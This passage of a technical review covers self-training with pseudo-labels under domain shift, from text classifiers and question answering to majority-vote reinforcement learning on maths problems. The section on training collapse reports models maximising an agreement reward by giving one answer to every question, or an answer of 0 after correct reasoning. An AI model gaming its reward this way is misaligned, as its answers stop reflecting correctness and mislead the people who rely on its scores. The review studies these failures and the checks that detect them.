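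For each category, Gera and colleagues ranked the texts by the margin between the best and second-best scores. They kept the top 1% of the unlabelled pool, or 100 texts per category in a pool of 10,000. They then trained the model on these texts and repeated the process once. In each text they kept, they also hid the word closest in meaning to the predicted category, such as "thrilled" in a text labelled "joy".

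The table shows accuracy averaged over five runs, first for all eight datasets together and then for ISEAR, a dataset of emotions.

| Model | All: before | All: no words hidden | All: words hidden | ISEAR: before | ISEAR: no words hidden | ISEAR: words hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 61.9 | 69.8 | 71.7 | 56.0 | 48.0 | 65.3 |
| DeBERTa | 63.5 | 71.7 | 72.8 | 58.5 | 52.2 | 59.5 |
| RoBERTa | 57.4 | 68.6 | 70.9 | 52.0 | 48.1 | 56.7 |

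Accuracy rose for every model on every dataset when words were hidden. It rose by 8 to 32 points on the four topic datasets, but only 0.5 to 2.8 points on film and product reviews, where accuracy was already above 90%.

On ISEAR, training on confident predictions without hiding any words made all three models worse. The texts with the most confident predictions probably contained the name of the emotion or a close synonym, so training on these texts taught the models to rely on that word. Hiding the word forced the models to use the rest of the text.

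In seven of the eight datasets, the categories are equally common, and the selection rule keeps the same number of examples from each category. The rule therefore matches the true category proportions in those seven datasets, but a team working with real data may not know these proportions.

### Product reviews

The gains are smaller when the task stays the same and only the subject changes. Ye and colleagues tested their rule, which takes the lowest-entropy predictions from each class in turn, on English Amazon reviews of books, electronics, beauty products and music. The model labelled each review positive, negative or neutral. They froze XLM-RoBERTa and trained a small network on top of it, using 5,000 labelled reviews of one kind of product and unlabelled reviews of another.

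Over all 12 transfers, average accuracy rose from 67.1% to 69.2%. Each score is an average of five runs, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points. (Another table in the paper has baseline scores that average 66.2%, which would make the gain about 3 points.)

Most of the gain came from transfers where the unadapted model did badly. Self-training added an average of 3.9 points on the six transfers with the lowest starting scores and 0.3 points on the other six, two of which got worse.

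For six of the transfers, Ye and colleagues also trained a model on 4,000 labelled reviews of the target product, which averaged 75.0% accuracy. On the same six, the unadapted model averaged 65.1% and the self-trained one 68.1%, so self-training closed very roughly 30% of the gap. The estimate is imprecise because the test reviews were not the same in both cases.

Two features of the experiment favour self-training. The classes are equally common, as in most of the datasets above, and the model adapts to the same reviews it is tested on, without seeing their labels. It may therefore do better on those reviews than on new ones.

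A method that uses no pseudo-labels, and instead trains the network to represent source and target reviews similarly, did slightly better, at 70.1%. Ye and colleagues reached 71.9% by adding two losses to self-training, one of which trains the network to represent reviews with the same label more similarly.

The experiments also included transfer from English to German, French and Japanese, using only positive and negative reviews. When the product stayed the same, self-training raised average accuracy from 90.9% to 91.3%. When both the product and the language changed, it raised accuracy from 89.1% to 90.6%.

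Liu and colleagues found a similar gain with BERT on Amazon reviews. Accuracy was 89.2% with source labels alone, 90.1% with entropy-based self-training, and 91.5% with cycle self-training, which adds their reverse check on the source labels. Entropy-based self-training removed about 8% of the errors, and cycle self-training removed about 21%.

### Finding answers in a passage

In extractive question answering, the model receives a question and a passage and marks the words in the passage that answer it. It gives each token a probability of starting the answer and a probability of ending it, and the confidence comes from these two probabilities. F1 measures how many words the predicted answer shares with the correct one.

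Huang, Huang and Lee (2021) tested multilingual BERT on four Wikipedia-based datasets in English, French, Korean and Chinese, in *Improving Cross-Lingual Reading Comprehension with Self-Training*. They trained the model on one language and had it answer unlabelled questions in another. In each round, they started again from the source-trained model and trained it on the answers with a confidence above 0.7.

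F1 rose for all 12 language pairs, by 1.7 to 8.7 points and by 5.6 on average. Most of the gain came in the first round. From English to Korean, for example, F1 rose from 75.6 to 82.0 in the first round, then to 83.3 and 84.0. The published scores don't include a measure of spread, but gains on all 12 pairs are unlikely to be due to chance.

The averages don't show the losses on some types of question. After one round of transfer from Chinese to French, F1 rose by 12.2 points on "how" questions but fell by 13.2 on "why" questions.

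Adapting to new subjects and styles within English was harder. In *Source-Free Domain Adaptation for Question Answering with Masked Self-training*, Yin, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained RoBERTa on SQuAD, the English dataset from the previous study. They then adapted it separately to several other datasets, each time using 1,000 unlabelled questions, five rounds of self-training and a confidence threshold between 0.5 and 0.7. The table shows F1 for plain threshold selection, their baseline for their own method.

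| Target | Unadapted | Self-training | With target labels | Headroom | Share of headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 60.17 | 62.92 | 79.33 | 19.16 | 14% |
| HotpotQA | 65.71 | 66.81 | 79.41 | 13.70 | 8% |
| NewsQA | 57.20 | 57.98 | 71.91 | 14.71 | 5% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 61.69 | 61.95 | 75.01 | 13.32 | 2% |

On a fifth target, a set of questions about clinical records, F1 rose only from 47.76 to 48.48, so plenty of room for improvement doesn't guarantee a useful gain.

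The thresholds in the two studies are not directly comparable, because Huang and colleagues describe their confidence as the sum of the start and end probabilities, while Yin and colleagues multiply them. If both probabilities are 0.6, the sum is 1.2 and the product is 0.36, so the same answer would pass a threshold of 0.7 in one study and fail it in the other. The cross-language study also had far more unlabelled questions, because it used the whole training set of each target language.

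The full method from Yin and colleagues adds a small module that protects the parts of the network most useful on the source. It recovered 18% to 34% of the same headroom and needed surprisingly little target data. Ten unlabelled questions from Natural Questions raised F1 from 60.2 to about 65.1, and 1,000 questions raised it to 66.3. A model can hardly learn a new subject from ten questions, so it may have learned something simpler, such as how long the answers should be, or the extra module may account for part of the gain.

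Confidence also grew much faster than accuracy. With a threshold of 0.7 on HotpotQA, about 40% of answers passed in the first round and more than 80% in the third. In later rounds, most of the thresholds tested let nearly all answers through. But the final model's answers exactly matched the correct ones only 54% of the time, so by then the filter was letting most errors through.

Yue, Zeng and colleagues (2022) recovered more accuracy in *QA Domain Adaptation using Hidden Space Augmentation and Self-Supervised Contrastive Adaptation*. They started with BERT trained on SQuAD and used a confidence threshold of 0.6, but they kept the source labels in training and added noise by blending synonyms into the questions and blanking out parts of the passages' representations inside the network. Another loss term made the model's representations of source and target answers more similar to each other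 and less similar to those of the surrounding words.

Average F1 over five targets rose from 50.9 to 61.4. Training with all the target labels gave 73.9, so the full method closed 46% of the gap, compared with 32% without the additional loss term. Yue and colleagues searched for the best noise settings and reported scores on development data, so target labels may have influenced these results.

### Tests with no gain

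*Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) found no benefit from pseudo-labels on text. WILDS is a collection of datasets with shifts that occur in practice. The paper added unlabelled data to eight of them, including two text datasets.

In the first task, a model decides whether online comments are toxic. Its score is its accuracy on the group of comments it handles worst, where the groups depend on the demographic identities a comment mentions. In the second task, a model predicts the star ratings of product reviews by people not in its training data. Its score is its accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, so about 90% of reviewers get more accurate predictions.

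The table gives averages over several runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Training | Toxicity, worst group | Reviews, 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Source labels only | 66.6 (1.6) | 54.2 (0.8) |
| With pseudo-labels | 66.9 (2.6) | 52.3 (1.1) |
| With continued pretraining on the unlabelled text | 65.7 (2.3) | 53.9 (0.7) |
| With true labels for the unlabelled text | 69.4 (0.6) | 56.4 (0.8) |

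The 0.3-point gain on toxicity is far smaller than the variation between runs. On reviews, pseudo-labels lowered performance by 1.9 points, almost as much as true labels would have raised it.

Even with true labels for all the extra text, the scores rose by only 2.8 and 2.2 points, so there was little to gain in either case. Sagawa and colleagues point out that models can do badly on small groups even with a large amount of labelled data. Self-training is the wrong remedy in that case because missing labels are not the main problem.

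In the toxicity test, the model also could not adapt to the target directly, because all 1.5 million unlabelled comments came from outside the target data. This doesn't explain the loss on reviews, where the model had about 269,000 unlabelled reviews by the target reviewers.

The result also covers only one simple kind of self-training, Lee's method of updating the pseudo-labels after every batch. That method also did badly on microscope images of tissue from a new hospital, where it lowered accuracy from 82.0% to 67.7%. Noisy Student, which trains a model fully before relabeling anything and distorts the images during retraining, raised accuracy to 86.7%.

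Sagawa and colleagues did not try Noisy Student on text, and they used no augmentation (random changes to the inputs during training) on either text dataset. Slow relabelling may not have been enough without augmentation. When they ran Noisy Student that way on a dataset of wheat photographs and one of molecules, it scored slightly below the unadapted model on both.

One strength of this study is that Sagawa and colleagues chose the settings using labelled data from outside both the source and the target, so the scores did not benefit from tuning on target labels.

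The serious case for expecting more consistent gains comes from work on images. In *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021) adapted image classifiers with pseudo-labels and with entropy minimisation. Accuracy improved across network designs, kinds of pretraining and types of shift, and the results depended little on the settings. Many of the shifts were corruptions such as blur and noise, which make an object harder to see but don't change what it is. Dialect can change what a word means, so these gains may not carry over to text. They did not extend to every image dataset in WILDS either, since none of the methods beat the unadapted model on photographs from wildlife cameras in new places.

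### What the successful tests have in common

Headroom is necessary and explains much of the difference between the toxicity and topic results, but the biomedical questions show that it isn't sufficient. Three other conditions also seem to matter.

The unlabelled text has to suit the task. When Gera and colleagues self-trained BART on product reviews, its accuracy improved slightly on the reviews but fell by 19 points on ISEAR, an emotion classification dataset. Self-training on one set of topics, however, raised accuracy on each of the other sets by 1 to 11 points.

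*Rethinking Semi-supervised Learning with Language Models* reports an even clearer failure. The labels came from the target and the unlabelled text from elsewhere, the reverse of the usual arrangement. A model trained with 100 labelled examples from SST-2, a set of short film reviews, scored 84.0. Two self-training methods scored about 83 when the unlabelled text also came from SST-2, but only 47 and 49 when it came from IMDB, another set of film reviews. Mismatched text can also help, as when unlabelled product reviews raised the score on IMDB from 88.7 to about 92.

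The second condition is class frequency. Almost all the gains on topics and product reviews came from datasets with equally common classes, using rules that select equal numbers of examples from each class. The Arabic work on sarcasm, where the classes were unequal, also needed this balancing. None of these studies shows how well equal selection works when the true class shares are far from equal.

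Third, the better results usually involve more than a confidence filter. Hiding a word turned a drop in performance into a gain on ISEAR, and in question answering, noise and extra loss terms were accompanied by much larger recoveries. This fits the earlier calculation that a confident pseudo-label changes a model very little unless something else makes the example harder.

### Other uses of the same effort

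A team with unlabelled text can instead continue pretraining on it before fine-tuning. *Rethinking Semi-supervised Learning with Language Models* compared this with five self-training methods, all starting from RoBERTa. The table shows the paper's results without distribution shift. The self-training column gives the best of the five methods in each case. This favours self-training, because a team would not know in advance which method to pick.

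| Dataset | Labelled examples | Labels alone | Best self-training | Continued pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 20 | 83.3 | 94.4 | 86.9 |
| | 100 | 88.7 | 94.7 | 90.9 |
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | 40 | 74.7 | 75.0 | 82.6 |
| | 100 | 84.0 | 86.2 | 85.4 |
| News topics | 40 | 84.6 | 87.5 | 84.0 |
| | 200 | 88.0 | 89.5 | 88.7 |
| Product ratings | 250 | 53.1 | 56.6 | 58.4 |
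| | 1,000 | 57.2 | 59.3 | 60.6 |
| Question topics (Yahoo) | 500 | 65.4 | 68.0 | 68.8 |
| | 2,000 | 68.5 | 69.6 | 71.5 |

Neither self-training nor continued pretraining is best on every task. On IMDB, self-training with 20 labels did as well as ordinary training on 23,000 labels, which scored 93.9. On SST-2 with 40 labels, four of the five self-training methods scored between 37 and 43, while continued pretraining added 8 points.

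Continued pretraining is the safer choice when unlabelled text is scarce. With 500 labels for the Yahoo topics, self-training needed about 20,000 unlabelled questions to match training on the labels alone. In tests with enough labels but little unlabelled text, continued pretraining never did worse than training on the labels alone, while self-training did worse in 33% to 67% of cases, depending on the dataset.

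However, it made no difference on the two WILDS text datasets, possibly because BERT's original training text already resembled online comments and reviews.

Another option is to use a stronger model. *Enhancing Semi-supervised Learning with Zero-shot Pseudolabels* (Chung and Chen, 2025) presents ZeroMatch, which trains BERT on a few true labels, BERT's own confident predictions and labels from a large prompted model. The labelled, unlabelled and test texts all come from the same dataset, so the study does not test a shift between source and target, but it does compare self-training with prompting a larger model.

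| Method | Yahoo topics, 250 labels | Product ratings, 125 labels | News topics, 20 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-training with BERT | 64.8 | 45.0 | 88.1 |
| Prompting GPT-4o, no labels | 68.8 | 59.1 | 86.3 |
| BERT trained on GPT-4o's labels | 67.7 | 56.9 | 86.1 |
| ZeroMatch with GPT-4o's labels | 70.9 | 60.1 | 88.5 |

On two of the three tasks, GPT-4o without any labels beat self-training, by 4 and 14 points. BERT gained most of this advantage when trained on GPT-4o's labels, which helps teams that can't afford to run a large model on every text. Chung and Chen caution that GPT-4o may have seen these public datasets in training, so its advantage could be smaller on private data. The advantage could also be larger with the best models of 2026, which are far ahead of GPT-4o.

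Training on another model's labels works poorly when those labels are inaccurate. In the same study, a weaker model labelled the Yahoo questions with 35% accuracy, and BERT trained on those labels reached 36%. ZeroMatch still reached 67% with the same labels because it also learned from 250 true labels and its own confident predictions.

The last alternative is to label a few hundred target examples. This was clearly better for tagging Arabic parts of speech, where the model had to learn new tags. Results in question answering were mixed. The full method from Yue and colleagues beat training on 10,000 target labels on TriviaQA (65.9 to 60.7), matched it on NewsQA, and lost to it on SearchQA (48.8 to 67.0). The models with 10,000 labels may not have trained on SQuAD first, which would put them at a disadvantage.

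### Signs of failure

A team could catch many of the failures above by running checks on its own data. Some checks need a labelled target sample, but a few hundred examples are enough for a first look.

| Sign | Check | Target labels needed? |
|---|---|---|
| True target labels would barely raise the score | Train on part of a labelled sample and test on the rest | Yes |
| The unlabelled text differs from the text the model will be used on | Train a classifier to tell them apart, and read the texts it separates most easily | No |
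| The predicted class shares are impossible | Compare the shares over all predictions with what is known about the target; the total variation distance gives a minimum error rate | No, but rough class shares |
| The kept set lacks a class, or contains mostly short and easy texts | Count its classes and text lengths, and read some kept and some rejected texts | No |
| A single word accounts for many of the confident labels | Hide the word and see whether the prediction changes | No |
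| Nearly all predictions pass the filter after a few rounds | Label a sample of the newly accepted predictions in each round | Yes |
| The average improves but one class, group or type of question gets worse | Score each one separately before and after self-training | Yes |
| The gain is no larger than the variation between runs | Repeat the whole procedure with different random seeds | Yes |
| Continued pretraining on the same text works as well | Run it as a comparison, with the same labels and test set | Yes |

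## Self-training when the model writes free text

A language model that writes out the solution to a maths problem may produce hundreds of tokens, but its softmax covers only the next token. Unlike a tagger, it does not choose from a fixed list of labels, so self-training it requires another way to score confidence.

### Confidence without a list of labels

One option is to measure confidence by the average log probability of a response's tokens. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer responses tend to score lower. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response has a probability of 0.35 and a 100-token response has one of 0.00003. Averaging the log probabilities gives both responses the same score, equivalent to 0.9 per token. The score still reflects uncertainty about wording as well as content. A model may be certain that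 the answer is Paris but unsure whether to write "Paris" or "The answer is Paris".

A team can also ask the model to state its confidence, which small models do badly. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tested Gemma 3 4B, which has about 4 billion parameters, on 1,000 trivia questions. The model got 57.2% right but stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of all the questions. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.554, compared with 0.701 for the entropy of its first token's probabilities.

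Measuring confidence by agreement takes more computing because the model answers the same question several times, choosing its tokens partly at random. A program extracts the final answer from each response, and the confidence is the share of responses that give the most common answer. If seven out of ten responses end in 12, the confidence in 12 is 0.7. In the tests by Zollo and colleagues, agreement among 100 answers was much better than token probabilities at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Agreement works best for short answers such as numbers, because two essays almost never match.

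### When the most common answer is right

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. The most common answer in 100 responses is then almost certainly right, even though about 60 of the responses are wrong. Researchers call choosing the most common answer a majority vote, although that answer doesn't need more than half the votes.

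Suppose 45% of the responses share one error, perhaps because the model keeps misreading the same phrase, and 40% are right. Sampling more responses then makes the vote more likely to pick the error. With 33 responses, the error wins nearly 60% of the time and the right answer about a third of the time. With 1,000 responses, the error wins more than 95% of the time.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of this for questions with two possible answers. Let m be the number of responses, and let γ be the distance between 0.5 and the model's chance of being right. If that chance is above 0.5, the vote is wrong with a probability of at most

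e^(−2mγ²)

If the chance that a single response is right is below 0.5, the majority vote is right with at most that probability. With 33 responses, the vote is wrong at most 7% of the time for a model that is right 70% of the time, and at least 93% of the time for one that is right 30% of the time. Wang and colleagues add that a team generally cannot tell when the majority is wrong without outside information.

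### Using the vote as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on rewards for its own responses instead of on correct responses written by someone else. The reward usually comes from comparing the final answer with the true one. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, replace the true answer with the majority answer:

1. The model writes 64 responses to an unlabelled question.
2. A program extracts the final answers, and the most common one becomes the pseudo-label.
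3. Each response that matches the pseudo-label gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0.
4. Training on 32 of the responses makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely.
5. The updated model answers the next questions and produces new pseudo-labels.

How much training raises or lowers an answer's probability depends on its reward minus the group's average reward. In the example with scattered errors, the average is 0.4, so right answers get +0.6 and wrong ones get −0.4. In the example with a shared error, the average is 0.45, so the shared error gets +0.55 and the right answers get −0.45. The model then gives that error more often, and the next vote is more one-sided. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) argues that this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not it is correct.

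If all the responses agree, each earns the average reward of 1, so training makes none of them more or less likely. The model therefore learns least from the questions on which it is most confident, just as a classifier learns little from confident pseudo-labels.

Zuo and colleagues explain why the method can work on hard questions, where the vote often produces a wrong pseudo-label. A wrong response still gets the correct reward of 0 as long as it differs from that pseudo-label. At the start of training on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, they found that only 37% of the pseudo-labels were right but 92% of the rewards were, because the model's wrong answers varied widely.

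However, reward accuracy can be misleading. Suppose two out of ten responses share an error, seven each contain a different error, and one is right. Seven of the ten rewards are correct, but training reinforces only the two responses with the shared error and makes the right one less likely.

### Gains on maths questions

Zuo and colleagues trained each model separately on the questions from four tests, without the answers, and then scored it on the same questions. The table shows the percentage of correct responses before and after training.

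| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC (competition maths) | MATH-500 | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 to 40.2 | 35.6 to 68.1 | 46.7 to 83.4 | 29.1 to 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 to 24.0 | 32.6 to 59.3 | 55.8 to 83.2 | 33.2 to 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 to 10.0 | 23.3 to 32.3 | 48.6 to 63.7 | 30.8 to 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 to 46.7 | 57.8 to 69.1 | 82.3 to 89.3 | 48.1 to 53.0 |

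These gains are far larger than most gains for classifiers and taggers, but some of the improvement probably comes from learning to finish an answer properly. Before training, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 questions right and 22.3% of the hardest. The gap is so small that the model was probably losing marks for some reason other than difficulty, such as rambling or giving its answer in the wrong form. After training, its responses to the easiest questions were 73% shorter, and 71.2% of them were right.

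Results from Wang and colleagues support this reading. They started from a version of the same model that its developers had already trained to follow instructions. Before any self-training, this version scored 73.2% on MATH-500. TTRL had raised the original version to about the same score, from 32.7% to 73.0%, but it raised the instruction-trained version by only 4.7 points. The two studies sampled responses with different settings, so the comparison is approximate.

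A second question is whether training only teaches the model to give in a single response the answer it could already find by voting. Zuo and colleagues found that it did more than this on AMC, where the small model's average accuracy after training was over 20 points higher than its initial majority-vote accuracy. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) compared majority-vote accuracy before and after training and found only limited gains.

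### When training collapses

Shafayat and colleagues used almost the same reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three collections of maths problems, then tested it on problems from other competitions. Early in training, the model improved about as fast as one trained with the true answers, and at its best it was roughly twice as accurate as before training. When the model was trained on the largest and hardest collection, with 17,398 problems, its accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. On an easier training collection, it collapsed after more than two passes through the data.

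During the collapse, the reward suddenly rose while accuracy fell. The model wrote essentially random text, followed by nearly the same final answer to every question. The reward is based on agreement among responses, so the model could maximize it by giving the same answer regardless of the question, which is an extreme form of confirmation bias.

The text before the answer can also remain sensible. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B, after training on science questions, correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the correct formula for the maximum speed of a wheel, then answered 0. Both responses earned the full reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that a collapse on maths hardly changed scores on programming and general knowledge, probably because the model's reasoning stayed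 largely intact. But collapse from rewards based on entropy or certainty did affect those other tasks.

Some warning signs can be checked without labels. One is a rapid rise in the share of responses that give the majority answer. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), this share rose much faster when the model trained on majority-vote answers than when it trained on true answers, and accuracy did not rise with it. Another is the same final answer appearing more and more often across unrelated questions, which a team can check much as it would check how often a classifier predicts each class.

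Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse when they trained on the 30 questions of AIME 2024. They suggest that with so few questions, the model soon agrees with itself on each one, and the training signal disappears. But a small test set is not always safe. Wang and colleagues ran TTRL on 30 combinations of five models and six tests, and scored each model after a fixed amount of training rather than at its best point. Accuracy rose in 23 cases, fell in four, and collapsed before the end in three. Two of the collapses were on AIME 2025, where the models started below 1% accuracy, so there were hardly any right answers to vote for. In one of the four cases where accuracy fell, a 1.5-billion-parameter model dropped from 39.5% to 10.9% on multiple-choice maths.

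### Ways to delay or prevent the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **Stopping early.** They held out 1% of the problems with their true answers and stopped when accuracy on those peaked. The peak came at nearly the same step on all the other tests. This works well but needs labels.
- **Fixing the pseudo-labels.** The original model voted on every problem before training began, and those answers never changed. Training was much more stable, and accuracy was about as good as with constantly updated votes.
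- **Training on easy problems.** They kept the third of the problems on which the model agreed with itself most. This delayed the collapse, and accuracy approached that of a model trained with true answers on the whole collection.

The last remedy is fixed-size selection with agreement as the confidence score. On data with a real shift, this would probably favour questions similar to those the model can already answer, just as a confidence filter favours dialect comments similar to text the model already handles well.

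Later methods use the votes differently. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only if agreement is strong, and also uses the responses to rule out unlikely answers. Wang and colleagues make smaller updates on questions with weak agreement. Their method matched or beat the best of three other methods in 24 of 30 cases, though in two of those 24 every method collapsed.

Neither approach can correct a strong majority that is wrong. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes the same limit in a method that steps in when correct answers start to disappear from the vote, since the reward still depends on the model's own answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with a tool, adding outside evidence that can overturn a popular error. A tool can check a calculation much more easily than, say,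 the tone of a summary.

### Few of these experiments test a shift

Zuo and colleagues trained the model on the unlabelled test questions, which are the target data, but they did not first fine-tune it on labelled source data, so there is no source-target gap to recover. When they trained a model on one set of questions and tested it on the others, accuracy rose there too. Shafayat and colleagues describe their separate tests as out of distribution, but the training and test problems are all maths problems, many of them from competitions.

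GPQA, a set of science questions, is the closest thing to a new subject for the two models that specialise in maths. Training on it changed their accuracy by +1.2 and −1.4 points, compared with gains of 8 to 40 points on the maths tests. The models probably knew too little science for their votes to be useful, since they started at 24.9% and 29.1% on four-option questions, where guessing gets 25%. Wrong answers also scatter less over four options than over all possible numbers, so a shared error is more likely to win the vote.

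### Pseudo-labels from a stronger model

*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tests preference tuning on shifted data. Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of responses to make it favour the better one. In the main experiment, the source task was summarising Reddit posts and the target task was summarising news articles. Each model's score was its win rate, the percentage of cases in which another language model preferred its summary to a human-written one.

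The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B with ordinary fine-tuning on summaries and with DPO, a common form of preference tuning. Diversity is 1 minus the average similarity in meaning between 16 summaries of the same news article.

| Method | Training data | Source win rate | Target win rate | Gap | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Reddit, original data | 59.6 | 36.1 | 23.5 | 0.46 |
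| | Reddit, pseudo-labels | 72.4 | 44.2 | 28.3 | Not reported |
| | News, pseudo-labels | 95.7 | 83.4 | 12.3 | 0.07 |
| DPO | Reddit, original data | 89.9 | 58.1 | 31.8 | 0.24 |
| | Reddit, pseudo-labels | 90.5 | 62.9 | 27.6 | Not reported |
| | News, pseudo-labels | 95.8 | 78.5 | 17.3 | 0.07 |

Training on pseudo-labelled news cut the gap roughly in half with both methods. But the pseudo-labels came from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which is almost nine times as large as Llama-3.1-8B. Karouzos and colleagues marked every response from this teacher as better than the original human-written response, with no confidence filter. Llama-3.1-8B was therefore learning from a stronger model, like BERT trained on GPT-4o's labels, and the result is only weak evidence of what it could have learned from its own predictions.

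The experiment shows that the text the teacher summarizes matters as well as the teacher. Fine-tuning on the teacher's summaries of Reddit posts raised the target win rate by only 8 points, while fine-tuning on its summaries of news raised it by 47. A tenth of the pseudo-labelled news data worked about as well as all of it.

Two things make the improvement look better than it is. First, the judge preferred the teacher's news summaries to the human ones in 96.5% of 200 sampled pairs, so a model can win by imitating the teacher. Second, the gap depends on the model. OLMo-3-7B's gap was only 4.1 points after fine-tuning on Reddit and 4.6 after training on pseudo-labelled news, even though its target win rate rose from about 39% to 71%.

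The loss of diversity is easy to see in the summaries. Summaries of articles about food trends, a Greek island and football all began "The article discusses" and continued with what the author argued or described. About 10% of the summaries followed this template closely, almost the same share as in the teacher's writing, compared with 0.2% for models trained on the source. The judge did not penalise the repetition, because each summary reads well on its own.

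### A filter that removed the doubtful examples

Cacioli's experiment with Gemma 3 4B shows how a filter can damage stated confidence. The aim was to train the model to output the probability that its answer was correct. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of correct answers set its target confidence for that question, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

A filter then kept only the questions whose most common answer was correct, to avoid training the model on wrong answers. This removed 893 questions, including almost all those with low confidence targets. The remaining 1,107 mostly had a target of 95%, so the model could fit them well by stating 95% every time. The table shows the results on 1,000 new trivia questions.

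| | Before training | Trained with the filter | Trained without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with near-maximum confidence | 97.7% | 98.4% | 49.8% |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.554 | 0.509 | 0.774 |
| Accuracy | 57.2% | 49.6% | 49.7% |

The model was overconfident before filtering, and the filter removed the examples that could have corrected this. Without the filter, the model stated 5% confidence on about half the questions and was right on 22% of them; it stated 95% on the rest and was right on 77%. When Cacioli shuffled the confidence targets among the questions, the AUROC was only 0.501, so the improvement came from the targets. The positive result needs repeating, because Cacioli added the unfiltered version only after the planned, filtered version failed, and used one model and one training run.

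The improvement was smaller on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that was not part of the training, where the AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616.

Both the filter and the confidence targets used the true answers, so this was not label-free self-training. Cacioli reports an AUROC of 0.999 for "self-consistency", but the self-consistency score counts how many of the ten answers are correct. A team without labels would have to count how many agree instead, and would then give a question with ten identical wrong answers a confidence target of 95%.
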